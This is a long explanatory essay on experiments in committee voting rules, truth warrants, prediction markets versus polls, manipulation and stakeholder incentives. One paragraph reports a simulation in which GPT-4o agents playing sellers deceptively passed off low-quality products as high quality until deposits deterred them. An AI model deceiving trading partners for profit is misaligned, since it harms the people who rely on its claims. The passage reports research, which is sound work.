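If all three members see blue, there is a 77% chance that blue is right. Each member's expected earnings are then about 22 points higher if the committee chooses blue instead of red, which is more than the 10-point bonus a member gets for voting red. But under majority rule, blue needs only two votes. A member who expects the other two to vote blue can therefore vote red and collect the bonus as well, but if two members do this, red wins.

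Majority rule also gives members a reason to lie. If only two of the three see blue, there is a 60% chance that blue is right, and choosing it gains each member eight points on average, less than the 10-point bonus a member loses by voting for it. The member who saw red can claim to have seen blue. The others may then believe that all three clues agree and vote blue, while the liar votes red, keeps the bonus and still gains the eight points. When the vote has to be unanimous, the liar must vote blue too, and so loses more than the lie gains.

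In the unanimous version, members had up to three ballots to agree, and if they still disagreed, the computer counted all their votes as red. Breitmoser and Valasek also ran both versions with a bonus of 15 points and a shared reward of 35.

| | Majority, 10-point bonus | Unanimity, 10-point bonus | Majority, 15-point bonus | Unanimity, 15-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth after seeing red | 90% | 96% | 79% | 94% |
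| Told the truth after seeing blue | 84% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Group chose blue when all three saw blue | 61% | 83% | 60% | 83% |
| Group chose red in all other cases | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |

When all three members saw blue, requiring unanimity raised the share of groups that made the best choice by 22 or 23 percentage points. Raising the bonus by half barely changed that share, though it made lying more common under majority rule. Breitmoser and Valasek estimate that 20% to 26% of participants were free-riders under majority rule, meaning they tended to report blue falsely and vote red themselves. They estimate that there were none under unanimity. At least over this small range of payments, the voting rule mattered more than the size of the bonus.

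The best choice here means the one that earned the members most, which was not always the colour more likely to be right. When two members saw blue and one saw red, blue was more likely to be right, but the bonuses made red more profitable. People outside the committee who only wanted the right answer would have preferred blue.

The bonus also differed from a stake, because members earned it for voting red even when red was wrong. The rewards that blockchain courts give jurors for voting with the majority are closer to this bonus, since they too depend only on votes. But such a court couldn't simply require unanimity, because then no juror would ever be in the minority and the reward would no longer depend on how anyone judged the case.

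Groups did better under majority rule than the theory predicted. With the 15-point bonus, the theory predicted that they would always choose red, but they chose blue 60% of the time when all three members saw blue. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, conclude that people read too much into the clues and greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would decide the result. Downs's voters stay ignorant because they know how little one vote matters, but these participants apparently didn't know this, which helped their groups.

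### Juries with nothing staked

Groups can pool their members' knowledge quite well when no member is rewarded or penalised for their own vote. In *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014), participants again received private clues about which of two colours was right, and a majority vote decided their group's choice. Everyone in a group earned the same amount if it chose correctly and nothing otherwise, so they had a stake in the group's decision but not in their own individual judgement. The groups were right 85% to 90% of the time.

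One version required everyone to vote, another let people abstain, and a third let them abstain and made voting costly. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the three. Clues for one colour were more reliable than clues for the other, and when people could abstain, those with the more reliable clues voted more often. So people with less reliable clues sometimes abstained without any threat of a fine, as the theory of voluntary voting predicts.

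However, all the participants received their clues for free, so the experiment tested whether a vote combines what people already know, but not whether they would have made the effort to find out. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention an experiment by Shineman in which compulsory voting gave people more incentive to become informed than voluntary voting did, which suggests that a deposit isn't the only way to get members to study.

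Unanimity doesn't always help. In an experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey in 2000, between 30% and 50% of participants voted against their own clue under a unanimity rule, and majority rule produced better decisions. Participants got no personal bonus for voting either way, so unanimity had no free-riding to prevent. When they could share their clues in a trial vote first, most of the difference between the rules disappeared. Goeree and Yariv found the same in 2011 when they let people talk freely before voting, and the groups also made better decisions. If members of the cooperative have no personal reason to favour one side, letting them compare what they know before they vote probably matters more than whether the vote has to be unanimous. Requiring everyone to agree may be worth the extra time if some members do have such a reason, for example when the roofer's cousin sits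 on the panel.

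## Experiments that attach money to posts and claims

The cooperative's board can't tell which comments members would stand behind. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, and several colleagues have proposed that people show this with a "truth warrant". The author of a claim puts up money, and anyone who gets the claim ruled false can take it.

*Truth warrants*, a doctoral thesis (Nichols, 2025), describes how members can back a claim with a deposit. Suppose a member posts that the solar installer's last three customers cut their bills by a quarter, and deposits $50. Anyone can challenge the claim, and a jury then decides whether it is true. If the jury finds it false, the challenger receives the $50. If the jury finds it true, the member gets the deposit back. *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks*, an article from R Street, a think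 tank that favours the idea, describes a version in which the member also gets the deposit back if nobody challenges the claim. Members can still post without a deposit, so sharing an opinion or a guess is free.

The warrant should cost honest people much less than it costs liars. If challengers contest one warranted claim in five and juries never err, a member who is 95% sure of the claim expects to lose 50 cents, while a member who knows it is false expects to lose $10. Unlike a bettor, the member can't win money by being right, so the reward has to be something else, such as more readers or more trust.

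A warrant also reminds people to think about whether a post is true, and the reminder may help even without money. In *Self-certification* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2024), participants could share only posts they declared to be true. They shared less misinformation than people who were only asked whether each post was true, according to Scimex's press summary, *How do we convince people to stop sharing misinformation on social media?* An experiment on warrants therefore has to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the money.

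### Ten cents on a headline

Nichols ran three preregistered experiments with 5,277 participants in total. In the first, 1,490 social media users each saw 20 news headlines, half of them true, and decided which to share. Everyone started with 50 cents. Sharing a headline that earlier raters had found interesting earned 5 cents, and sharing one they had found boring cost 5 cents, whether or not it was true. Nichols chose these payments to imitate platforms that reward attention.

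One group could only share or not share. A second could also endorse a headline as true when sharing it, at no cost. The third could endorse too, but gained an extra 10 cents if the headline was true and lost 10 cents if it was false. The third experiment repeated this with 1,784 people and 16 headlines each. It left out the free endorsement and added a group that received no payments for sharing. The differences and ratios that Nichols reports imply roughly these rates:

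| Group | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | True per false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: paid for interest only | 34% | 44% | 0.78 |
| First experiment: free endorsement | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |
| First experiment: endorsement with 10 cents at stake | 59% | 36% | 1.64 |
| Third experiment: no payments | 32% | 24% | 1.31 |
| Third experiment: paid for interest only | 36% | 52% | 0.70 |
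| Third experiment: endorsement with 10 cents at stake | 59% | 40% | 1.48 |

The free endorsement raised the ratio from 0.78 to 1.00 because people shared more true headlines and as many false ones as before. Adding the money raised it to 1.64, and people also shared fewer false headlines. The sharing rate for true headlines minus the rate for false ones rose by about 33 percentage points in total, 10 from the free endorsement and 23 from the money.

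Some of those 23 points are weaker evidence for warrants than they seem, because the experiment paid people directly for sharing true headlines. Sharing a true but boring headline cost 5 cents without an endorsement and earned 5 cents with one. Someone certain that a headline was boring would still do best to endorse it if they were more than 75% sure it was true. The fall in false headlines is better evidence, because people could still earn 5 cents by sharing an interesting false headline without endorsing it.

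Nichols looked separately at the five interesting but false headlines that each person saw. People with free endorsements shared an average of 1.95 without endorsing them, and people with money at stake shared 1.40, giving up about 3 cents each. Nichols suggests that warrants may encourage a habit of accuracy that carries over to posts without one. But some participants may have misunderstood the rules. About 17% of those with money at stake got at least one of two questions about the payments wrong, compared with 3% of those with free endorsements. Anyone who thought that all false headlines carried a fine would also have avoided sharing them.

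Extra effort explains very little of the improvement. Once Nichols removed unusually fast and slow responses, people with money at stake spent about a quarter of a second longer on each headline than people who could endorse for free. That extra time accounted for roughly one percentage point of the gap. They probably didn't need to study the headlines much, since most people could already tell true from false. Readers in the second experiment gave true headlines an average accuracy rating of 5.1 out of 7 and false ones 2.2. The money seems mainly to have changed which headlines people were willing to share.

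The third experiment makes warrants look more like a fix for a bad incentive. People who weren't paid to share passed on only 24% of the false headlines. Payment for interest more than doubled that figure, and warrants lowered it only to 40%. The people with warrants had a slightly better ratio than the unpaid group because they shared far more of everything. In this experiment, removing the reward for attention reduced the sharing of false headlines more than adding a reward for truth did, although few platforms would want to remove that reward.

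Nichols's design also left out the hardest parts of a real warrant. Fact-checkers had already classified the headlines, so nobody had to judge a dispute. The software settled every endorsement correctly, as if each had been challenged. If challengers had contested only one in five, the 10-cent fine would have averaged 2 cents, less than the 5 cents that an interesting headline earned. A real warrant returns only the author's own money, but these participants earned 10 cents for a correct endorsement, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of threatening a loss. Losses came out of 50 cents the researchers had just given the participants, who couldn't end below zero.

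### What readers made of the endorsements

A board that reads comments also needs to know whether a warrant is a good reason to believe them. In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. Some headlines had a label showing that an earlier participant had shared them, or had both shared them and warranted them as true.

| | True headlines | False headlines | Gap |
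|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 5.05 | 2.12 | 2.93 |
| Endorsed at no cost | 5.21 | 2.42 | 2.79 |
| Endorsed with money at stake | 5.41 | 2.41 | 3.00 |

The label made true headlines more believable, especially when readers knew the endorser had risked money. It also made false headlines more believable, by about 0.3 points, whether or not money had been at stake. Readers were therefore hardly better at telling true from false among labelled headlines than readers who saw no labels. The label can still help across a whole feed, because people in the first experiment were 19 percentage points more likely to endorse a true headline than a false one.

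In the third experiment, the readers had first shared headlines themselves. A warrant raised these readers' ratings of true headlines by 0.29 points and had no detectable effect on their ratings of false ones. Nichols suggests that people who have used warrants may be better at interpreting them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison, and most readers on a real platform would never have issued a warrant.

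Van Alstyne presented this line of work in *Truth is Warranted* (2026) at an economics conference in Toulouse. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 manuscript by Nichols and others as reaching the same two conclusions: people offered warrants share more true and less false information, and readers find warranted messages more accurate.

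### Advertisements with a deposit

Nichols, Van Alstyne and others have also tested warrants on advertising claims, where the loss from a lie is easier to measure in money. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports an experiment with 250 people and 5,208 rounds of product sales. The participants bought goods from computer-controlled sellers that advertised everything as high quality. All participants saw the sellers' ratings, and half also saw which advertisements carried a warrant.

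A high-quality product cost the seller $6 to make and was worth $14 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2 and was worth $6. Both sold for $10, or $12 with a warrant. Without a warrant, a seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $8, twice the $4 profit on an honest sale. With a warrant, the cheated buyer could claim the $8 difference in value, which cut the dishonest seller's profit to $2. An honest seller with a warrant made $6.

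A warranted product sold about 0.31 more units per round, compared with 0.16 more for each extra point of reputation (one more positive rating, net of negative ones). The researchers conclude that warrants are nearly twice as effective as reputation signals, but by the same estimate, two extra points would increase sales about as much as a warrant. Warrants look more useful for sellers without a record. They brought a product's first sale forward by about 3.3 rounds in a seven-round game.

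Buyers may have liked the warrant because it worked as insurance. A buyer of a warranted product gained $2 whether the advertisement was honest or not, since a successful challenge made up for the bad product. A reader misled by a false news story gets no such refund unless they challenge it themselves. The people in this experiment also risked nothing of their own on a claim, because software made all the claims. The platform ruled correctly on every challenge. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, with more attention to how the software sellers deceived people.

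Lei and colleagues then replaced the human buyers as well, in a simulation where OpenAI's GPT-4o language model played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds of trading. A seller earned $6 on each product by cheating and $4 on an honest high-quality sale, but a cheat who lost a challenge over a warrant made a net loss of $2. With warrants, the average number of bad products that sellers passed off as good in each run fell from 46 to 14, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

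The averages come from only five runs of each version, and the deposit may not be what caused the drop. The buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have cheated without issuing a warrant and kept the full $6, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depended heavily on what the models read. In later runs, the researchers let the sellers exchange messages and planted news of financial trouble in them. False sales then fell to between 7 and 10 a run even without warrants, a larger drop than warrants had produced.

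### Bounties on news stories

Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert, have designed a similar scheme for journalism, which they call truth bounties. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) describes it. A newspaper stakes money on the accuracy of a story and displays an icon to show readers that it has done so. A reader who thinks the story is false clicks the icon to file a challenge, perhaps at any time within a year. An arbitrator then decides the challenge.

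Challengers pay a fee, so they also have something to lose. Arbel and Gilbert suggest a single-digit percentage of the bounty, with a minimum amount, and expect experience to show the right level. A fee of this size would stop only the weakest challenges. If the bounty is $10,000 and the fee is 5%, anyone who thinks they have more than about a one-in-20 chance of collecting it has a reason to file, unless preparing the case takes a lot of work. A newspaper with many outstanding bounties could spend much of its time defending true stories.

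Margolin and Wang, in *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media*, would make users accept some liability for any post they want to be eligible to spread. They are targeting people who publish many messages to find the few that go viral. These people currently lose nothing when a message is false. Liability on every message would add up quickly for them, but someone who posts occasionally would hardly notice it.

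During the 2012 US presidential campaign, InsideHook reported on Truth Market, a website that offered money for refuting political claims. Sponsors could put thousands of dollars behind a claim. Anyone then had 90 days to challenge it, and a panel with scientific training judged the evidence.

### Who decides what is true

All these schemes need somebody to rule on disputes. In *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*, a sequel to their description of truth bounties, Harper and Bambauer (2026) first raise the difficulty that many disputed statements are neither plainly true nor plainly false. For example, the number of cancer deaths is rising, but the death rate adjusted for an ageing population is not. A newspaper that staked $10,000 on "cancer deaths are rising" would win or lose depending on which measure the arbitrator preferred. News stories also change from hour to hour, so the parties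 would have to agree on which version the bounty covered.

Harper and Bambauer expect that arbitrators will need something like the legal test of whether a statement is materially misleading, which is hard for ordinary people to apply. Retired judges could apply it, but they are expensive, and many people already distrust experts. Both sides will also put pressure on whoever decides.

Nichols proposes randomly chosen juries of ordinary users with mixed politics, citing studies in which such groups judged news about as accurately as experts did. That would spare platforms and governments from deciding what is true. Juries work best for claims that a juror can check in a few minutes. Nichols acknowledges that finding an arbitrator people accept is the main obstacle to using warrants, and that the experiments avoided this problem. If the platform paid jurors for siding with the majority, they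 would have the same incentive as the roofing jurors to guess what the others will say.

Another law professor, Enrique Guerra-Pujol, suggests prediction markets on conspiracy theories, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. These markets need an arbitrator unless the contracts never settle. If they never settle, traders can profit only by predicting what others will pay, so a popular theory could keep a high price even if the evidence for it is weak.

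### Who can afford to speak

A $1,000 deposit is a much greater burden for a tenant complaining about a large company than for the company itself. Supporters reply that warrants are voluntary, that honest people get their money back, and that people could stake their reputation where money would be inappropriate. Nichols would also set the deposit in proportion to the size of the audience, so a post to a few friends would need very little.

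These replies help less if platforms give warranted posts more prominence, as Harper and Bambauer suggest they might, because people who can't afford a deposit would then reach fewer readers than before. A deposit also costs money even if it is always returned. A newspaper that staked $1,000 on each of 20 stories a day, and allowed a year for challenges, would have $7.3 million tied up at any time. If that money could otherwise earn 5%, the paper would give up $365,000 a year. Harper and Bambauer doubt that newsrooms with shrinking revenues will volunteer for an additional risk they don't control.

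Mistaken rulings make the problem worse. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026), which Van Alstyne co-wrote, studies a compulsory scheme similar to the warrant, in which a platform checks some advertisers and fines those whose advertisements do harm. In one example, a small firm whose advertisement benefits the public values a slot at $1, and a large firm whose advertisement does harm values it at $2. The platform checks one advertiser in ten, and its checks are inaccurate. It fines the harmful firm half the time and the beneficial one 40% of the time.

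The fine has to exceed $40 to drive out the large firm, which has only a one-in-20 chance of paying it. But the small firm gives up once the fine passes $25, so raising the fine removes the useful advertisement before the harmful one. The platform could avoid this only if its checks were more than twice as likely to fine the harmful firm as the useful one. Parker and colleagues add that very large penalties may fall hardest on people who are cautious or short of money. If the warrant were voluntary, the small firm could advertise without a deposit, but it would lack the credibility that the large firm could buy.

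### Before anyone objects

Arbel and Gilbert's scheme would allow challenges for up to a year after a story appears. A campaign could therefore warrant a false claim a week before an election and influence voters long before any ruling. In Nichols's second experiment, a warrant made false headlines slightly more believable, and a campaign might accept losing a $10,000 bounty for that effect.

A larger deposit would make this less attractive. In the market experiment, the researchers could calculate the right amount because they knew how much a seller gained by cheating. They also show that the deposit has to grow as challenges become less likely. If a lie is worth $10,000 and has a one-in-four chance of costing the liar the deposit, the deposit must exceed $40,000 to deter it. But nobody can work out in advance what a false story is worth to a campaign, and the size of its audience is only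 a rough guide. Buyers in the experiment could also see how many challenges a seller had lost. A similar record for posters would protect readers from repeat offenders, but not from someone who needs to be believed only once.

Harper and Bambauer's last objection is that many people don't much want the truth, and prefer news that flatters their own side. Nichols's results support this only in part. A warrant made headlines more believable to political moderates but not to strong partisans. But with 10 cents of their own at stake, strong partisans became more selective about what they shared, by almost exactly as much as moderates did.

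## Head-to-head comparisons of markets with polls and discussion

The cooperative can get a probability without a market by asking each member for one, scoring the answers when the bill arrives, and combining them with a formula. Forecasting researchers call this a prediction poll. Participants stake nothing, so if markets consistently beat polls, that might be evidence that stakes help.

The largest experiments comparing markets with polls and discussion come from the tournament in which Chang and colleagues studied accountability. Five university groups competed for four years from 2011, on about 500 questions. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned most of them to different forecasting systems.

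### A market against a poll

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and others reported on more than 2,400 volunteers who forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some volunteers traded with one another in a market and competed on earnings. The rest stated probabilities and competed on Brier scores. These forecasters worked alone or in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

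In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers used a formula to combine the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, the team polls beat the market. Atanasov puts the reduction in errors at 10% to 20% in *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* (Scientific American).

Some of this advantage may have come from teamwork, since team members could share what they found while traders worked alone. The polls' lead was also largest early in long-running questions, when traders may have preferred to use their funds on questions that would settle sooner.

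Atanasov also found that forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated their knowledge modestly. This matters for markets, which rely on traders to recognise when they know more than others. In follow-up research, Atanasov found that traders often misjudged when to bet more. The language models in Todasco's experiment did better at this, since their largest bets were almost always right.

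### Asking the traders what they believe

In the third season, the project assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. Before placing an order, a trader had to state the probability that the event would happen. The prices and the stated beliefs therefore came from the same people, who had seen the same information, so comparing them separates the effect of the market from the effect of who took part.

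The researchers then combined the beliefs in steps and compared the results with the market price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, then moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Dropping old beliefs closed about 60% of the gap between the plain average and the market. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and a plain average counts a belief from the first week as much as one from yesterday, whereas a market price comes from the latest trade.

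Weighting forecasters by their record then made their combined beliefs more accurate than the market. Each forecaster received a weight between 0.1 and 1, based on their accuracy on closed questions. The formula raised the weight to the fourth power, so a forecaster with a weight of 0.5 counted one-sixteenth as much as one with a weight of 1. A market also gives successful traders more influence, because they accumulate money and can place larger bets.

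The last step, extremising, corrects for an average being too cautious when people know different things. Suppose the chance that the bill will fall starts at 50%, and Ruth and Omar each find separate evidence that justifies 70%. Together, their evidence justifies about 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. The project replaced an average p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. If Ruth and Omar had read the same article instead, 70% would have been right and the corrected forecast would have been too high. Extremising helped the least of the three steps in this experiment.

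The final difference between beliefs and prices was not statistically significant (p = .15) and was equivalent to putting a 67.6% probability on the right answer instead of 66.3%. But a simple average of the price and the combined beliefs was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the traders knew something that the price didn't reflect. This counts against the idea that anyone who disagrees with the price will trade until it reflects what they know. About 16% of orders would even have lost money on average if the trader's own stated probability had been right.

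The market still did better shortly before a question closed, provided buyers and sellers were offering similar prices, but traders' stated beliefs did better when the answer was months away. Those beliefs may also have benefited from the market, because traders saw the current price before they stated a probability. People answering a poll without a market would not have that information.

These results help explain why markets beat simple polls. Here the market beat the plain average of its own traders' beliefs by 0.056. Because the same people supplied both, neither better selection of participants nor extra effort can explain the gap. It came from how the two methods combined people's beliefs, and a formula could combine them at least as well as the market did.

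However, a formula needs data, and the project set its formula using results from earlier seasons. Atanasov says about twenty questions were enough to start giving more weight to skilled forecasters. A cooperative that forecasts one electricity contract a year would need twenty years to collect that many.

### Choosing better forecasters

Each season, the project also moved forecasters who had finished in the top 2% of their market or poll group into groups of their own. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these proven forecasters with the others on 136 questions in the fourth season. The ordinary groups had just over 400 people each, while the proven groups had 122 in the market and 139 in the poll.

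| | Market | Team poll, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Proven forecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using proven forecasters lowered the Brier score by about 0.045. Using a poll instead of a market lowered it by only 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Even the plain average of the proven forecasters' answers scored 0.166, better than the ordinary poll with its weighting. With just two of the ten proven teams, about 26 people, the plain average still scored around 0.176.

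Part of this advantage may reflect how the project treated its best forecasters. They had a special status, worked with other successful forecasters in the poll, and could attend workshops with travel paid. They were also unusually active, with the average proven forecaster answering more than 70% of the questions and making over five forecasts on each. Selecting people by their record may therefore also select those who will put in the most work.

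The proven forecasters weren't randomly assigned to the market or the poll either. Many chose which to join, and most of those stayed in the team polls they already knew. This makes the small difference between the two systems harder to interpret, but is less of a problem for the much larger difference between proven and ordinary forecasters.

The polls clearly beat the market in the 2017 study, but the two were later statistically tied, probably because the market had improved. The earlier market had to match buyers with sellers, while the later one used Hanson's logarithmic market maker. In the third season, the project randomly assigned traders to one design or the other, and Hanson's scored 0.211 against 0.245 (lower is better). The difference was largest on questions with few traders, and a cooperative would usually have few.

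Markets were less useful than polls for finding good forecasters among ordinary participants. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls but 0.20 in markets, where one large bet could decide a trader's season. Taleb and Sandis expect betting to remove unskilled forecasters, but these results suggest that would take a long time. Markets and polls were equally good at identifying the very best forecasters. When they later worked in the same poll, people who had qualified through the market forecast as accurately as newcomers who had qualified through polls.

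### What the traders could lose

None of these markets took money from people who were wrong. Traders started each season with 10,000 play dollars, which they couldn't cash in. Those who took part often enough received a gift certificate, worth $250 in most seasons, however well they forecast. Traders and people in the polls both competed for a place on the leaderboard and promotion to the top group.

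The experiments therefore compare two ways of collecting and combining forecasts from people competing for rank. They don't test whether the threat of losing money improves judgement. Atanasov says it remains unknown whether strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders would put the market ahead.

Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares a poll with a real-money market on decisions by four central banks, such as whether to raise interest rates. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, Good Judgment's proven forecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket averaged 0.159 (lower is better). But Good Judgment sells these forecasters' predictions, and it compared a selected group with a market that anyone could join. Given the results in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, the forecasters' lead isn't surprising, and it is weak evidence about the effect of money.

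Projects that repeat published experiments offer a fairer comparison. Researchers first answer a survey about how likely each finding is to replicate, then trade on the same findings with money from the organisers. They earn nothing for accurate survey answers but keep more money if their trades are right. In the psychology project from Stockholm, published in 2015, the market predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly and the survey 58%.

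Later projects narrowed the market's lead. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects covering 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time, and the surveys about two-thirds of the time. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.56 for average survey answers. Staking money can explain at most this small difference. It may explain less, because the surveys came first, which gave traders more time to think, and traders could learn from each other's trades.

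Betting markets have only a small advantage elsewhere too. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports and film forecasts. It found that two or three pieces of information provided nearly all the predictive power, so a market had little opportunity to do better. The sports fans polled may have been influenced by the markets, though, because many fans see the betting odds before they form an opinion.

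### Markets against meetings

Most groups talk instead of using polls or markets. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons why discussion often fails to bring out what members know. People keep quiet when others' statements make them doubt their own information, or when they fear disapproval. A secret bet avoids the disapproval, but it also hides the bettor's reasons.

Suppose four members of the cooperative have to choose between two solar installers. All four know the same two good things about installer A. Each also knows one good thing about installer B that nobody else knows. Together they know four points for B and two for A, but each member knows two for A and only one for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

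Discussion can solve the problem if members mention what only they know, but a market may not solve it. Each member has reason to bet on A, and when the price of A rises, the others become more confident in A. Nobody can tell from the price that each trader also has a different reason to prefer B.

*Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2020) tested groups and markets on problems of this kind. Groups did better when members had no conflicts of interest, and markets did better when members had some. That makes sense, because a member who earns a commission from installer A has a reason to withhold bad news about A or mislead the others. Participants nevertheless trusted groups more than markets to find the hidden answer, so the cooperative might prefer a meeting even when someone attending has a conflict of interest.

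A group can also discuss a question in writing through the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and often their reasons, and then revise their own. In laboratory tests by Healy and colleagues (2010), this kind of repeated poll beat an ordinary market when the information was complex and there were few traders. A company or cooperative would often face both conditions.

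In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong compared markets with ordinary face-to-face meetings, more structured meetings and the Delphi method. Their 227 participants answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. On individual questions, markets were worse than ordinary meetings three times and never better, while Delphi was better than ordinary meetings twice and never worse. Markets also improved little on a simple average of the estimates participants had made beforehand, and participants rated markets the least satisfying and most difficult method.

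People didn't each hold different pieces of the answers to those questions, so the market had less information to combine than it would in a forecast that draws on many people's knowledge. The experiment is still a reason not to expect trading alone to improve a group's guesses.

### Traders who want to mislead

If the board will buy solar panels whenever the market price implies a lower bill, the installer may accept losing $500 on bets that push the price up. Hanson argues that such a manipulator can even be useful, because other traders profit by betting against them and so have a reason to learn more. The manipulator takes the losing side of the bet, which Milgrom and Stokey showed rational traders would otherwise refuse.

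Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this argument in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. The other traders don't know exactly where the manipulator wants to push the price, but they know where manipulators push it on average and allow for that, so the average push has no effect. The remaining uncertainty makes it more profitable to be well informed, which can make the price more accurate.

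In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory market. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount that it would not pay, and the rest knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other participants knew that these traders wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

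That experiment used a market design from the 1980s that may be less reliable than it seemed. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to repeat the original results in a larger experiment, although a modified design combined traders' information well. Hanson and colleagues had reproduced the original result in their own experiment, so the later failure doesn't invalidate their finding, but it makes the finding harder to generalise.

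A year later, Oprea and others made the test harder by adding observers who watched the market and tried to guess the correct answer. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a particular answer, whether or not it was right. The observers still guessed as accurately as they did without manipulators. But manipulators paid for their own trading losses in both experiments, and each would have preferred the others to make the expensive bets.

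*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed that restraint. Eight traders bet on whether a hidden event was black or white by trading a coupon that paid 100 if it was black and nothing if it was white. Each had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. In most rounds, a manipulator who knew the answer also joined, with a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator did not have to cover any trading losses, and could earn money only by getting the people watching the market to invest in the wrong colour.

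Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price justified by all the clues together was 0.69. It was still 0.59 when the researchers gave the traders more cash, so extra cash alone didn't ruin the market. With manipulators, the correlation fell to 0.02. Observers could still learn something from offers nobody had accepted, because the manipulators mainly affected completed trades.

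This is a serious result for anyone who wants to base decisions on a market, but it rests on one session of each version. The prices weren't very good without manipulators either. In three rounds of the original version, the clues implied a 1.5% chance of black, yet the average price was between 44 and 56. In four rounds of the session with manipulators, none took part. The clues in those rounds justified prices of about 6, 80, 94 and 99, but average prices stayed between 56 and 63. These traders may have been worse at using their clues, or the possibility of a manipulator may have made them distrust the price.

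In the experiments reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers could use market prices to choose a policy. They made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and chose worse policies even when they only suspected manipulation. So the installer might be able to make the cooperative's market useless without placing a bet.

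Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation outside the laboratory, in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people traded points that they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up with points that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

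A five-point change in price may last because traders can reasonably assume that somebody has learned something, while a very large jump might make them more suspicious. Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices recovered better in markets that had more traders and more activity, and when the same question was also traded on another site. A market on the cooperative's electricity bill would probably have only a few traders, and nobody else would be running one on the same question.

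## Field data on people whose own money depends on their decisions

In most of these experiments, people could lose only points or money the researchers had just given them. Bank executives, fund managers and lenders can lose large amounts of their own money, and there are years of records of how their decisions turned out. Like people who vote with a blockchain project's tokens, they usually have a stake in the outcome rather than a bet on a particular statement.

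But nobody assigned these stakes at random. Suppose some members of the cooperative buy shares in its solar scheme and then forecast its output better than everyone else. Owning the shares may have made them follow the scheme more closely. Or they may have bought the shares because they had already calculated that the scheme would do well. Economists call the first explanation incentive and the second selection. Making every member buy shares would improve the forecasts only if ownership changes how people behave.

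### Bank chief executives in 2008

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, checked whether chief executives with more of their own money in their banks did better in the financial crisis. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive of the 95 large US banks they studied held $35.6 million in the bank's shares and options. The typical holding was worth about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million, and both firms collapsed in 2008.

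Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared these holdings with each bank's share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. They measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. Returns were 9.6 percentage points lower where this gain was one standard deviation higher, which here means nearly five times as large. Profit as a share of shareholders' capital was 10.5 points lower in 2008. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no statistically significant relationship with returns.

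Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that the chief executives sold off their holdings in 2007 or 2008, which suggests that they didn't see the crash coming. They lost enormous sums as a result. This counts somewhat against the idea that people see risks more clearly when they have a lot to lose, because these executives had unusually strong reason to look for them.

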